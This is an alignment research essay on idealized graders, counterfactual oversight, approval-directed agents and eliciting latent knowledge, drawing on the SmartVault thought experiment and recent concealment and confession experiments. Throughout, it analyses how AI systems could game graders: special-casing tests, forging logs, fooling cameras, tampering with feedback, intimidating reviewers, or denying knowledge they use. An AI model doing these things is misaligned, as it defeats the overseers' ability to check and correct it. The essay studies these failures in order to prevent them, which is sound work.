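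In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel recalls his example of first kisses. To compare all the first kisses someone might have, a judge would need to know what each would be like as a first kiss, but after experiencing several, the judge could no longer experience another as a first. Gwern's summary distinguishes two kinds of judge. A "serial" judge lives through the possible lives one after another and remembers them, so the later lives differ from what they would have been for the original person. An "amnesia" judge forgets each life before starting the next, but may reach conflicting verdicts at different times, which then have to be weighted somehow. Sobel's deeper worry is that the limitations removed by idealizing "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

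Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks why the original person should accept the judge's verdict. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what they care about. A person can have ideals that conflict with their current motives, and it isn't obvious that a fully informed version of those motives has the authority to settle what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals can be among a person's motives, so a fully informed self would take them into account.

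Gwern replies that Sobel's objections work only if the judge must never make a mistake. If a roughly accurate ranking is enough, the judge doesn't need perfect knowledge of every life. Gwern also describes a thesis by Anton Tupa, who argues that a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible theories of well-being, although he considered the objections serious.

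These replies seem fairly persuasive for grading, where a rough ranking is often enough. An AI that has to choose between two career plans doesn't need to know exactly how good each would be. But Sobel's and Rosati's objections are a reason to doubt that more information always makes a grader a better judge for a particular person. A grader that has experienced a thousand careers might find every ordinary one dull, which would make it a poor guide to what a school-leaver should do.

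### Why an idealized verdict should count

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raises a more basic difficulty. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to improve the watch. Enoch argues that if a person's desires determine what is good for them, there is no comparable reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. Choosing the idealization that gives plausible answers doesn't help, because it assumes we already know which answers are right.

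Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream taste test. A careful tester would have people cleanse their palates between samples, make sure they were equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. The tester can do this without knowing anyone's favourite, because the aim is to give people an accurate impression of each flavour. Similarly, a desire based on a false idea of something is not really a desire for the thing as it is, and informing the desire ties it to the actual thing. Enoch was not convinced and published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

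The two arguments apply to different parts of a grading rubric. The billing program's totals are right or wrong regardless of what any grader thinks, so the grader resembles the watch, and anything that makes it more accurate is an improvement. But whether a joke is funny depends on people's reactions. Sobel's reply justifies explaining a reference the grader missed, because the explanation helps it understand the joke. The reply less clearly justifies informing the grader about ten thousand similar jokes, if it would then no longer laugh at any of them.

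Developers also have an advantage over the philosophers Enoch criticises. What developers meant the AI to do is a standard outside the grader, so they can reasonably prefer whichever idealization best matches it. However, they can't choose the AI's goal directly.

### Ideal grades that developers could accept

An ideal grader is most likely to share the developers' verdicts if it knows the facts relevant to the task, reasons carefully about them and acts as an adviser to the real overseer. Robertson suggests that an adviser could be ideal while knowing only what is relevant. In the case of the double charges, the grader would only need to know about the fault and that the overseer was unaware of it. For a risky action such as moving the database, the grader should also judge the AI on what it could have known at the time, unless the grades fully reflect how bad a failure would be.

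Changes to the grader's values are harder to justify. Developers choose and instruct graders with ordinary human reactions in mind, and a grader who no longer had those reactions might reward things that nobody at the company wanted. Perhaps its values would be better than the developers', but then the AI would be aiming at something other than what they intended. Letting the grader revise the rubric helps if it does so to serve the developers' purposes. The ideal grade then moves towards the intended value, and aiming at that grade becomes hard to tell apart from following the developers' intent.

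Sometimes no version of the ideal grader is clearly the right one. A comment on Gwern's post suggests how to treat such cases. If some equally well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, perhaps the two lives are simply incomparable. Applied to grades, let *γ* stand for one acceptable way of idealizing the grader, and *G*\*<sub>*γ*</sub> for the grade that results. Action *a* is then determinately better than action *b* only if:

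E[*G*\*<sub>*γ*</sub>(*a*)] > E[*G*\*<sub>*γ*</sub>(*b*)] for every acceptable *γ*.

In the billing example, an ideal grader would rank the plain fix above both special-casing the tests and forging the log, whether it keeps to the rubric or revises it to suit the developers. But how it ranks the plain fix against the fix with a rewrite depends on whether it may revise the rubric. If both versions of the grader are acceptable, the ideal grade doesn't determine which of those two fixes is better. The same is likely to happen often with jokes, eulogies and advice about how to live, where there is little besides people's reactions to settle which grader is better.

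An AI still has to act in these cases, and what it does will depend on which idealization it has learned. Training may not have settled this. For example, if the AI's training tasks never involved an overseer who lacked important information, the replacement and adviser readings might have earned the same reward throughout.

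## Counterfactual oversight: acting on the judgment a person would give

One way to settle which judgment an AI should aim at is to have a real person occasionally give that judgment, so the AI has something definite to predict. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described such an arrangement in the 2010s. His post, copied on Arbital as *Human in counterfactual loop*, begins with three familiar kinds of supervision: a machine can run without people, do what a person tells it to, or act while a person watches and sometimes overrides it. Christiano adds a fourth, in which the machine does what it thinks a person would have told it to do and very rarely asks.

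### The coin and the prediction

Each time the machine needs a person's feedback, the loop runs as follows:

1. The machine flips a biased coin. In Christiano's example, it comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions.
2. On heads, the machine sends a person the details of the decision and asks for feedback, which can arrive long after the machine has acted.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the machine predicts the feedback that the person would eventually give on heads.
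4. It uses this prediction in its decision as if the person had really given it.

If F(a) is the person's feedback on action *a*, the simplest version of the machine picks the action with the highest E[F(a) | heads], the feedback it expects if the coin lands heads and the person is asked. As long as the machine can't predict the coin flip, this is an ordinary conditional forecast, like predicting the traffic if it rains, even though it may sound like a question about an imaginary world.

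A machine that makes a million decisions a day would consult someone about ten times a day, so hour-long reviews would take about ten hours of work instead of a million. This gives the reviewer much more time to think about each decision. A reviewer for a trading system could spend days on a trade that a live overseer might have a few seconds to approve, because the machine could act at once on its prediction of the reviewer's judgment. Christiano suggests that the reviewer could be a group or even a whole democracy, though with "a few practical issues".

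Trading also shows why anyone would want a person involved. A rule such as "buy whatever will cost more tomorrow" recommends the wrong purchase if a court freezes the asset or buying it is unethical. Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, but a machine that understands people fairly well could predict that a reviewer would object to such purchases.

The real consultations give the machine an event to predict. Christiano thinks a more capable machine might manage without them, by predicting what Bob would say if someone had trained him as an overseer. For less capable machines, he argues that the probability of a consultation should stay above zero, both because a reviewer who steps in once a century will have forgotten the job and because the machine needs data about the reviewer's judgments. The machine doesn't need an example of every case, since anyone who has heard "please be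 careful with those boxes" can tell that dropping them would be wrong.

Choosing the reviewed decisions at random also helps with differences between training and deployment. In ordinary supervised learning, developers train a model on labelled examples before deploying it, and those examples may differ from what the model meets later. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that under counterfactual oversight any decision can become a training example, and the selection happens only after the model has decided. If the model can't predict the selection, it can't distinguish reviewed decisions from the rest, so good behaviour on the reviewed ones should carry over to the others.

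This is reassuring about typical decisions but much less so about rare disasters. If a machine makes some terrible kind of decision 1,000 times, the chance with Christiano's coin that nobody reviews any of them is (1 − 0.00001)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 99%. The loop also needs a competent reviewer for as long as the machine runs, and Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* acknowledges that the loop has problems if the overseer can no longer oversee effectively.

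If the machine predicts people very well, every remaining failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that the person would have made too. Developers could measure the prediction errors. Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of some decisions and testing whether the AI or a human better predicts what people conclude after long deliberation. If the AI does, he thinks the objection to automating those decisions becomes much weaker. But randomly choosing when to consult a person doesn't make a machine cooperate, and he admits that a flexible system that wanted to cut people out of the loop would have many opportunities to do so.

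### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's 2014 proposal for an approval-directed agent applies a similar idea to everything an AI does. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a hypothetical person, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur contained a system that could answer questions in plain English, the code might be quite short. For each available action, it would query that system for the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

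Hugh rates actions rather than outcomes. If Arthur plays chess, he makes moves that Hugh would think are good, even if a stronger move would baffle Hugh. An action has to look good to both of them, so whichever of them is weaker limits the quality of Arthur's decisions.

Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after a very long time, with powerful computers, many assistants or the benefit of hindsight. Arthur would be of little use if Hugh had to do the rating himself in a few seconds. Hugh can also rate very small steps, such as which chess positions to examine next. A program that takes billions of steps, each of which Hugh would approve of after careful thought, could play chess much better than he does.

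Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur will do lacklustre work, and Hugh will probably notice. An AI that pursues a badly specified outcome, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it. This argument seems right about a lazy Hugh, but it is weaker if Hugh consistently overrates some kind of bad work, because Arthur will produce that work and Hugh will be happy with it.

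Even a well-informed Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. If he knows whether a bridge will collapse and gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur will accept a 1% risk of collapse and drive across, just as the AI with the database skipped the backup. Christiano proposes the same remedies as in that case, but adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes require Arthur to consult him even if Arthur already knows the answer. That way, Arthur will also ask when he only thinks he knows it.

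### From the actual grade to the ideal one

Arthur could aim at the rating Hugh would give today or at the rating a much better-informed Hugh would give, and these are points on a scale from the actual grade to the ideal grade. Suppose an AI has drawn up a plan for replacing a hospital's record system, and a manager has to score it:

| The manager's judgment | How developers could get an example of it |
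|---|---|
| Now, after a quick read | Ask for a score |
| After long thought | Allow a week, then ask for a score |
| With the AI's help | Let the manager question AI assistants, then ask for a score |
| With everything the AI knows | No general method is known |

Experiments on long thought are slow but possible, at least when the thinking lasts only days. Christiano worries that a person who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced they were living in a simulation. He therefore prefers something like a few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions, the result of which is also easier to predict.

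Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes how to obtain judgments with an AI's help. One learning system proposes an action, and 99% of the time the machine takes it. The rest of the time, a second system can challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from further AI agents that work in the same way but always allow a challenge. The machine then asks for a new proposal instead of carrying out the challenged one. Both systems learn from their scores, and each generation of assistants can help people evaluate a slightly more capable one.

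Developers could record thousands of scores this way. They would learn what scores people give after getting help, but not whether the help improved people's judgment. If an assistant argues persuasively for a bad plan, the manager's assisted score may be less accurate than the quick one, and an AI trained to predict assisted scores will learn to predict those errors.

The last row of the table differs from the others because developers can't run the experiment. They would have to give the manager everything the AI knew about the plan, including knowledge that exists only as patterns in its weights. They would then have to confirm that they had left nothing out, which would require knowing it all themselves. They can get around this in some cases where they already know what the AI will find. For example, they can plant a fault in the record system, let the AI discover it, then tell the manager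 about the fault and record an informed score.

There is no training data for the ideal grade where it matters most, when the AI knows something important that nobody else does. An AI could earn the same reward on all the available examples whether it aimed at the judgment the manager would give knowing everything the AI knows, or at the judgment the manager would give with as much help as people usually get in the trials. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer, involves a similar choice between a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

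### What an overseer cannot see

Missing knowledge also affects the reward. Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer everything an AI knows about how good its proposed action is. A standard example is an AI that must produce an original painting. The overseer likes the result but can't tell that the AI copied most of it from an obscure artist, so the copy gets the same reward as an original would. If copying is easier, training will probably favour it.

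One response is to reward only the actions that the overseer understands. The AI then has no reason to use knowledge it can't explain, and the overseer has to reject good plans along with bad ones. The other response is to reward actions that seem to have worked. Suppose an AI defends a network, and the overseer rewards it for every day the alarm stays silent. The AI can then earn as much by disabling the alarm as by stopping attacks. Both problems get worse as the AI comes to know more than its overseer.

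But oversight can be adequate without being perfect, as long as the AI can't tell which of two actions with the same expected score people would prefer if they knew what it knows. If a plan has a flaw that nobody could have found, the AI can't take advantage of the overseer's ignorance because it doesn't know about the flaw either. Oversight is inadequate when the AI can tell which action people would prefer but the score can't reflect the difference, as with the painting, where the AI knows which picture is the copy.

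Christiano's proposal in *Concrete approval-directed agents* meets this standard only if several hopes come true. AI systems must be almost as good at explaining why they want to do something as at choosing what to do. An operator with AI assistants must be able to evaluate the explanation as if she were as clever as they are. And the AI must not be able to find proposals that defeat the evaluation, for instance by threatening the operator or attacking her computer. He points out that training a drone on how well it flies looks much easier than getting it to explain each movement of its motors. He also withdrew one of his safeguards, a less intelligent filter that would screen messages to the operator, because cleverer systems might secretly communicate with it.

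### Does predicting a judgment remove the motive to deceive?

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post, follows an earlier discussion by Abram Demski in setting out an appealing argument that an approval-directed agent wouldn't manipulate people. If an AI wants a person to give it a high rating in the future, it may brainwash the person. If it instead judges its plans by what the person as they are now would think of them, a plan to brainwash the person gets a low score, because people don't want to be brainwashed.

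*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result about training. Suppose an agent can either do useful work or press a button. Its supervisor would rate the work 1 and the button press 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to any rating recorded at that moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning rates the action the agent has just taken, so working gets 1, pressing the button gets 0 + 10 = 10, and the agent learns to press the button.

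Their method draws two actions independently from the agent's current tendencies. The agent carries out one of them, and the supervisor rates the other. If the agent presses the button with probability *p*, the expected recorded ratings are:

- for a question about working: 1 + 10*p*
- for a question about pressing the button: 0 + 10*p*

Working always comes out ahead by 1, however often the agent presses the button, so training pushes the agent towards work. In a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled ratings avoided tampering and still did their tasks well.

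The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. An action that made the supervisor fond of button-pressing in particular would break this assumption. Uesato and colleagues also assume that the supervisor knows enough to rate actions accurately, and their experiments used artificial ratings that met this condition. The result therefore covers interference with the feedback but not work that fools an honest supervisor.

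Even the incentive to interfere can remain in the counterfactual loop. Feedback may arrive long after the machine has acted, so an action that intimidates the reviewer would raise the feedback given when the coin lands heads, and a good predictor would take this into account. Christiano's concrete version removes this incentive by having the operator score a proposal before anyone carries it out. But the operator still has to read the proposal, which may be misleading.

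The scores from the billing example show what this means in numbers. The proper fix gets 0.6, and special-casing the tests gets 0.9 if the reviewer misses the trick and 0.1 otherwise. If the reviewer notices with probability *d*, the expected score for the trick is:

0.9 × (1 − *d*) + 0.1 × *d* = 0.9 − 0.8*d*.

This is higher than 0.6 whenever *d* is below 0.375. An AI that predicts the reviewer's score accurately will then choose the trick, even though nobody may ever look at the code. The coin's probability isn't part of the calculation, so changing how often people are consulted affects the choice only if it changes how well the AI predicts or how carefully people review. More time and better assistants help because they raise *d*.

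Christiano wrote that one version of Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgments, but he also noted that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. An AI that searches widely for highly rated actions would presumably find more such mistakes.

The argument about brainwashing depends on the imagined person knowing the plan. If the AI predicts what the reviewer would think of "code that recognises the tests and fakes the answers", the score is 0.1. If it predicts what the reviewer would say after reading the code on heads, the score could be 0.9. Only the second prediction can ever be checked against a real response, when the coin lands heads. An AI that always imagined a judge who knew its plans as well as it did would not have this motive to deceive, but it would be aiming at something close to the ideal grade, and the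 loop supplies no examples of that grade.

### Designing the calculation and learning the goal

If developers write a program that queries a predictor and picks the highest-rated action, they can read the question in the code. They can also change it, for example by replacing "a few hours" with "a week" or specifying that Hugh knows about the trick. The predictor's output may still be wrong.

A model trained on grades has no such line of code. Even in Christiano's concrete version, the learning system that proposes actions is trained to get high scores when an operator reviews them. It might do so by predicting the operator's judgment, by pursuing reward, or by repeating habits that have worked before. Christiano doubted that searching through possible agents and selecting those that behaved well would produce an approval-directed agent. Data on approval would be scarce, developers would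 have little control over the agent's internal workings, and an agent that maximised approval in tests might not do so elsewhere. Training a large language model on grades is closer to this kind of search than to writing the calculation by hand, though the search isn't blind.

People do seem to acquire something like this goal, though. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes Alex, who takes pride in being honest because Hugh, whom he admires, values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval but wouldn't want to get it by faking honesty, because he imagines Hugh being appalled by that plan. The post suggests that a brain-like AI might work similarly, but warns that Alex may still deceive Hugh if other motives are stronger.

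This is evidence that such a learned goal is possible, but not that training on grades would often produce one. The imagined Hugh may also differ from the real one, or may not know how to judge a plan in advanced physics. A commenter on the post asked what would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what is good. In the counterfactual loop, a real reviewer can expose at least some errors whenever the coin lands on heads. A model that has only learned to imagine its grader may get no such correction once training ends.

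## What eliciting latent knowledge has to do with it

An AI has to work out what its own knowledge would mean to a person in order to imagine a grader who knows everything the AI knows. An AI that reports what it knows has to do the same, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) matters here. The standard account of that problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center.

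### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a huge number of locks and other devices, which an AI operates because they are too complicated for people. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

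This works well for simple plans, such as shutting a door in front of a robber. But a search through very complicated plans may find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The video then looks perfect, so people approve the plan. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this, partly because the owners would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

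The predictor must in some sense contain information about the picture, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after a robber had taken the real one. The proposal is therefore to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

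The obvious way to train a reporter is on scenes where people are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI could run the vault, so people could easily spot any tampering. The developers would then hope the reporter kept answering truthfully about scenes nobody could follow.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor and the people both use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate the probabilities of the others' values. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

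A direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into the person's variables. To say where the diamond is, it finds the diamond among the points in space and checks which of the person's descriptions fits that place. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

Here is what each reporter would say when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room:

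| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A door stops the robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| The robber takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

If all the training scenes are like the top two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly, and the training score can't favour either.

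Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse by giving the human simulator an advantage. Suppose there are 10,000 training answers, and in one scene a picture fooled the person who wrote the label. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, because it predicts that the person would be fooled. The direct translator matches only 9,999, because its true answer in that scene counts as an error. Training would then favour the human simulator unless something else about the learning process favoured the direct translator by enough to outweigh one error.

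Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about dealing with labelling mistakes. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could also train an AI to point out ways the person might be wrong, and recheck any label that has an unusually large effect on the reporter. Even one error in a billion labels might be too many, but Christiano and colleagues think realistic levels of care and paranoia could prevent it. That seems optimistic for grading language models, where many labels are matters of judgment.

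Another option is to do without people's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a training method that uses no external labels. It performs as well as training on correct labels on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA (factual questions) and GSM8K (maths problems). This avoids copying labellers' mistakes, but the researchers could confirm the method worked only because they already had the right answers.

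### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where that training would produce a bad reporter. The situation needn't be likely, because the aim is a method that works however the AI turns out to think.

The builder starts by looking for better labels. A human operator could run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. A viewer thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that copies this viewer now gets the answer wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

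The breaker replies that the reporter might copy a better viewer, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would catch the operator's tricks, because a careful enough person can recognise any trick that another person can invent. But it would still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody knows.

So the builder suggests having AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker objects that even if the assistants are honest, explaining something may take far more computation than predicting it. A model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might need much more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. The builder wants a method that needs little more computation than ordinary training, so people might still be unable to learn some of what the predictor knows. The reporter could then copy the best-taught person the developers could produce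 within that limit.

Since better labels aren't enough, the builder tries to penalise the human simulator for its complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, so the penalty might favour the translator. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more complicated. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, the entry for "a person is in the room" could be longer than a model of human reasoning.

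The builder next proposes penalising reporters that rely on the end of the predictor's calculation. The predictor presumably calculates the robber's theft of the diamond before it calculates what the video will look like. A direct translator can therefore answer from the earlier steps, while a human simulator needs the predicted video.

The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter could stop as soon as it knew either that the diamond was safe or that people would believe it was. It would be faster than the direct translator and would say that the diamond was safe.

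The Alignment Research Center then opened the game to the public. According to its *ELK prize results*, people sent in 197 proposals, and 32 won prizes. One group of proposals relied on continuity. Suppose a robber makes ten attempts to put a screen in front of the camera, each faster than the last, and only the tenth is too fast for the camera to catch. A human simulator would suddenly change its answer at the tenth attempt, although almost nothing had changed in the room. Developers could penalise such jumps. However, the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change to the text but a large change to what it describes, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

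The breaker's successes show that a reporter can match the labels of very well-informed people and still not report the predictor's latent knowledge. They don't show that training is likely to produce a human simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and he and his colleagues found it plausible at first sight that even the simplest method would produce an honest reporter.

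### From answers to grades

The two reporters resemble two ways of calculating a grade. Let *o* be what a grader can see and *w* be everything the AI knows about the situation. H(*o*) is what the grader would conclude from *o*, and T(*w*) is the AI's knowledge converted into the grader's concepts. If "score" is the number that the grader gives to a situation described in those concepts, and we leave aside mistakes in reasoning, then:

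- actual grade: G = score(H(*o*))
- ideal grade: G\* = score(T(*w*))

Suppose the rubric for the SmartVault gives 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it is gone. The AI can fit a better lock, which keeps the diamond safe 90% of the time and lets people see any theft. Or it can put up a picture that makes the diamond always seem to be there, though it is safe only 30% of the time. The lock has an expected grade of 0.9 from both the actual grader and the ideal one, while the picture has an expected grade of 1 from the actual grader and 0.3 from the ideal one. An AI that evaluates plans the way a human simulator answers questions will put up the picture, and one that evaluates them the way a direct translator does will fit the lock.

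Christiano and colleagues were writing about a reporter's answers rather than the ideal-grader goal, but their argument can be extended to it:

1. The ideal grade sometimes depends on facts that only the AI knows, such as the picture in front of the camera.
2. To estimate the ideal grade, the AI has to put these facts into terms that the grader's standards apply to. The rubric mentions a diamond, and says nothing about what occupies each point in space. The AI therefore needs the same conversion that a direct translator performs.
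3. Training grades don't single out this conversion. They come from real graders, so score(H(*o*)) fits all of them, including the mistaken ones. Score(T(*w*)) fits only when the grader's mistakes or ignorance don't affect the grade.
4. Trying to train an AI to have the ideal-grader goal therefore runs into the same difficulty as trying to train a direct translator. High grades can't tell the developers which calculation the AI has learned.

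Consulting real people at random, as in the counterfactual loop, doesn't get around this, because their judgments also depend on what they can see.

The argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. In the billing example, developers can understand the faulty test once someone finds it, so they can correct the grade and reward the AI for the honest fix. The first step matters most when only the AI could find the relevant fact.

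The second step is probably the most doubtful for language models. They learn from human writing, so they may already represent faulty tests and stolen diamonds in much the same terms as people do. The conversion would then be easy, and an AI might learn it without much help. Christiano and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that large language models also contain a lot of computation that nobody recognises, and that models might become harder to understand as they surpass people.

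An AI with the ideal-grader goal needs to translate only the facts that affect its grade, whereas a direct translator should be able to answer any straightforward question. But the AI also has to predict how a person would score a situation that no person has ever known about, which a direct translator doesn't have to do.

Another difference makes the AI's goal harder to identify than the reporter. A reporter has to produce an answer, so developers can ask whether that answer comes from the predictor's knowledge or from a model of a person. An AI that chooses actions can get good grades without estimating any grade. It might have learned a habit of fitting locks, or a goal of keeping diamonds safe. So even if developers had ruled out score(H(*o*)), they would still not know that the AI was using score(T(*w*)).

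### Using knowledge without reporting it

An AI that used the right conversion to choose its actions might still not tell anyone what it knew. In the SmartVault, it would fit the better lock but might never mention that the camera was easy to fool. As with the double charges, this depends on whether it imagines a fully informed reader or the real overseer. Conversely, an honest reporter would tell people about the picture but wouldn't change what the rest of the AI aimed at.

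Models can act on a fact while denying that they know it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 500 questions for which the best answer depended on the user's gender, such as questions about health guidelines. In one version, all the answers suited a woman, but none said the user was one. They also trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender. On new questions, it did about as well as a model that had been told the user's gender, yet it said it had no information about the user's gender. Similarly, the 13 models trained for *Did you lie?* (2026) reason openly about a hidden behaviour, such as dodging requests for meat recipes, but deny it when asked directly.

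These researchers trained the models to conceal things, so the results show that a model's reports can differ from its actions, not that they usually do. Developers can also train a model to report more. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a model does a task and then writes a "confession" about whether it did what the user asked. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps its reward for the task even if it admits to cheating.

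The reasoning is that telling the truth may be the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a false confession would fool the judge half the time. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average. An honest confession should often be easy to accept, because the model can show exactly what it did.

In one experiment, the model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to add labels such as "(12)" to sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge got worse at spotting these failures during training, but the accuracy of the confessions eventually rose to nearly 100%, even though the same weak judge was scoring them.

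Barak and colleagues found that the model was less likely to confess honestly when it had failed because it was confused. They also warn that it may not disclose things that nobody thought to ask about. The task is also limited as evidence about ELK because the judge can check a confession by counting the words in the sentence it points to. If the SmartVault AI used physics that nobody understood, people might be unable to check its confession even after reading it.

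### Recovering what a model knows

The most informative recent experiment on hidden knowledge used models that weren't built for studying it. Chinese developers train many of their language models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or to give false accounts of them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two of these models, both from the Qwen3 family, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. The models often give false answers about these subjects but sometimes give correct ones, so they must have some of the knowledge.

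They wrote 90 test questions with the help of another AI and used an uncensored model to assemble more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it revealed 73%. That training didn't contain the missing facts, so the model must already have known them.

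The models were also good at recognising their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's, the censored model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored one did.

However, no technique eliminated all the false answers, and some of the best ones seem to have worked by disrupting the models' ability to hide things. For example, filling the prompt with unrelated, ordinary conversations made the answers noticeably more truthful. An AI that was better at concealing things might not be so easily disrupted. Casademunt and colleagues could calculate the 73% only because another model had the answers. People had already written about all these facts in ordinary language, so the experiment tested whether a model would say something it could easily put into words, not whether it could translate knowledge that no person has.

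Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, come closer to the ideal-grader goal without asking the model what it knows. They tell the model during training how its evaluator is flawed, then describe a better evaluator when they put the model to use. They hope the model will draw on its own idea of what such an evaluator would want.

In their arithmetic experiment, the model saw a simple addition problem with a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale where *s* ran from 0.5 to 1.5. Before some technical adjustments, the rewards were:

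| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is higher | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

When *s* is above 1, the model gets more reward for agreeing with a wrong answer than for correcting it. If *s* is spread evenly over the range, it averages 1, so a model without information about *s* gets the same average reward for flattery as for honesty.

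At the end, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, which the model had never seen in training. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with the descriptions shuffled. But the results varied a lot between training runs, and the method worked in six of the nine and failed in the other three.

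This is encouraging, but the model didn't have to go far beyond its training, where correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1. The problem in the SmartVault is that no training example rewards the action that only a fully informed grader would prefer.

A second experiment trained a model on political writing with four labelled viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it for unbiased writing. The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same material without labels. Given the same request, the original model was even-handed in 82.0% of cases before any of this biased training. The labels recovered slightly less than half of the even-handedness lost in training. Harris and colleagues take these results to indicate only the direction of the effect, because the AI that scored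 the writing was closely related to the one that produced the training material.

To use this method for the ideal-grader goal, developers would have to describe an evaluator who knew everything the AI knew. The AI could take that description to mean either its own knowledge converted into human concepts or the best-informed kind of person it had come across in training. The second reading is the breaker's careful viewer again.

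### From honest answers to an acceptable goal

Solving ELK would also help more directly with the AI's goal. A grader who could question an honest reporter would know about the picture in front of the camera, so the actual grade would be closer to the ideal one. An AI that only wanted high grades would then have less reason to put up the picture.

The reporter wouldn't have to explain everything the AI knew. Christiano and colleagues focus on "narrow" elicitation, which means getting honest answers to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. Suppose you ask an AI whether the chair in front of you is the one you sat on a minute ago. The AI may think of the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting chairs in it. It doesn't have to teach you about fields, but it should say yes if the chair has just been standing there, and not if someone has swapped it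 for an identical one.

Such answers can't tell anyone whether a strange and distant future would be good. An appendix suggests reaching that judgment through a chain of people, each of whom makes only a simple choice:

1. You consider the versions of yourself who might exist tomorrow, depending on what the AI does, and choose the one whose judgment you would most trust. You might reject a version who has missed a meal in favour of one who has eaten.
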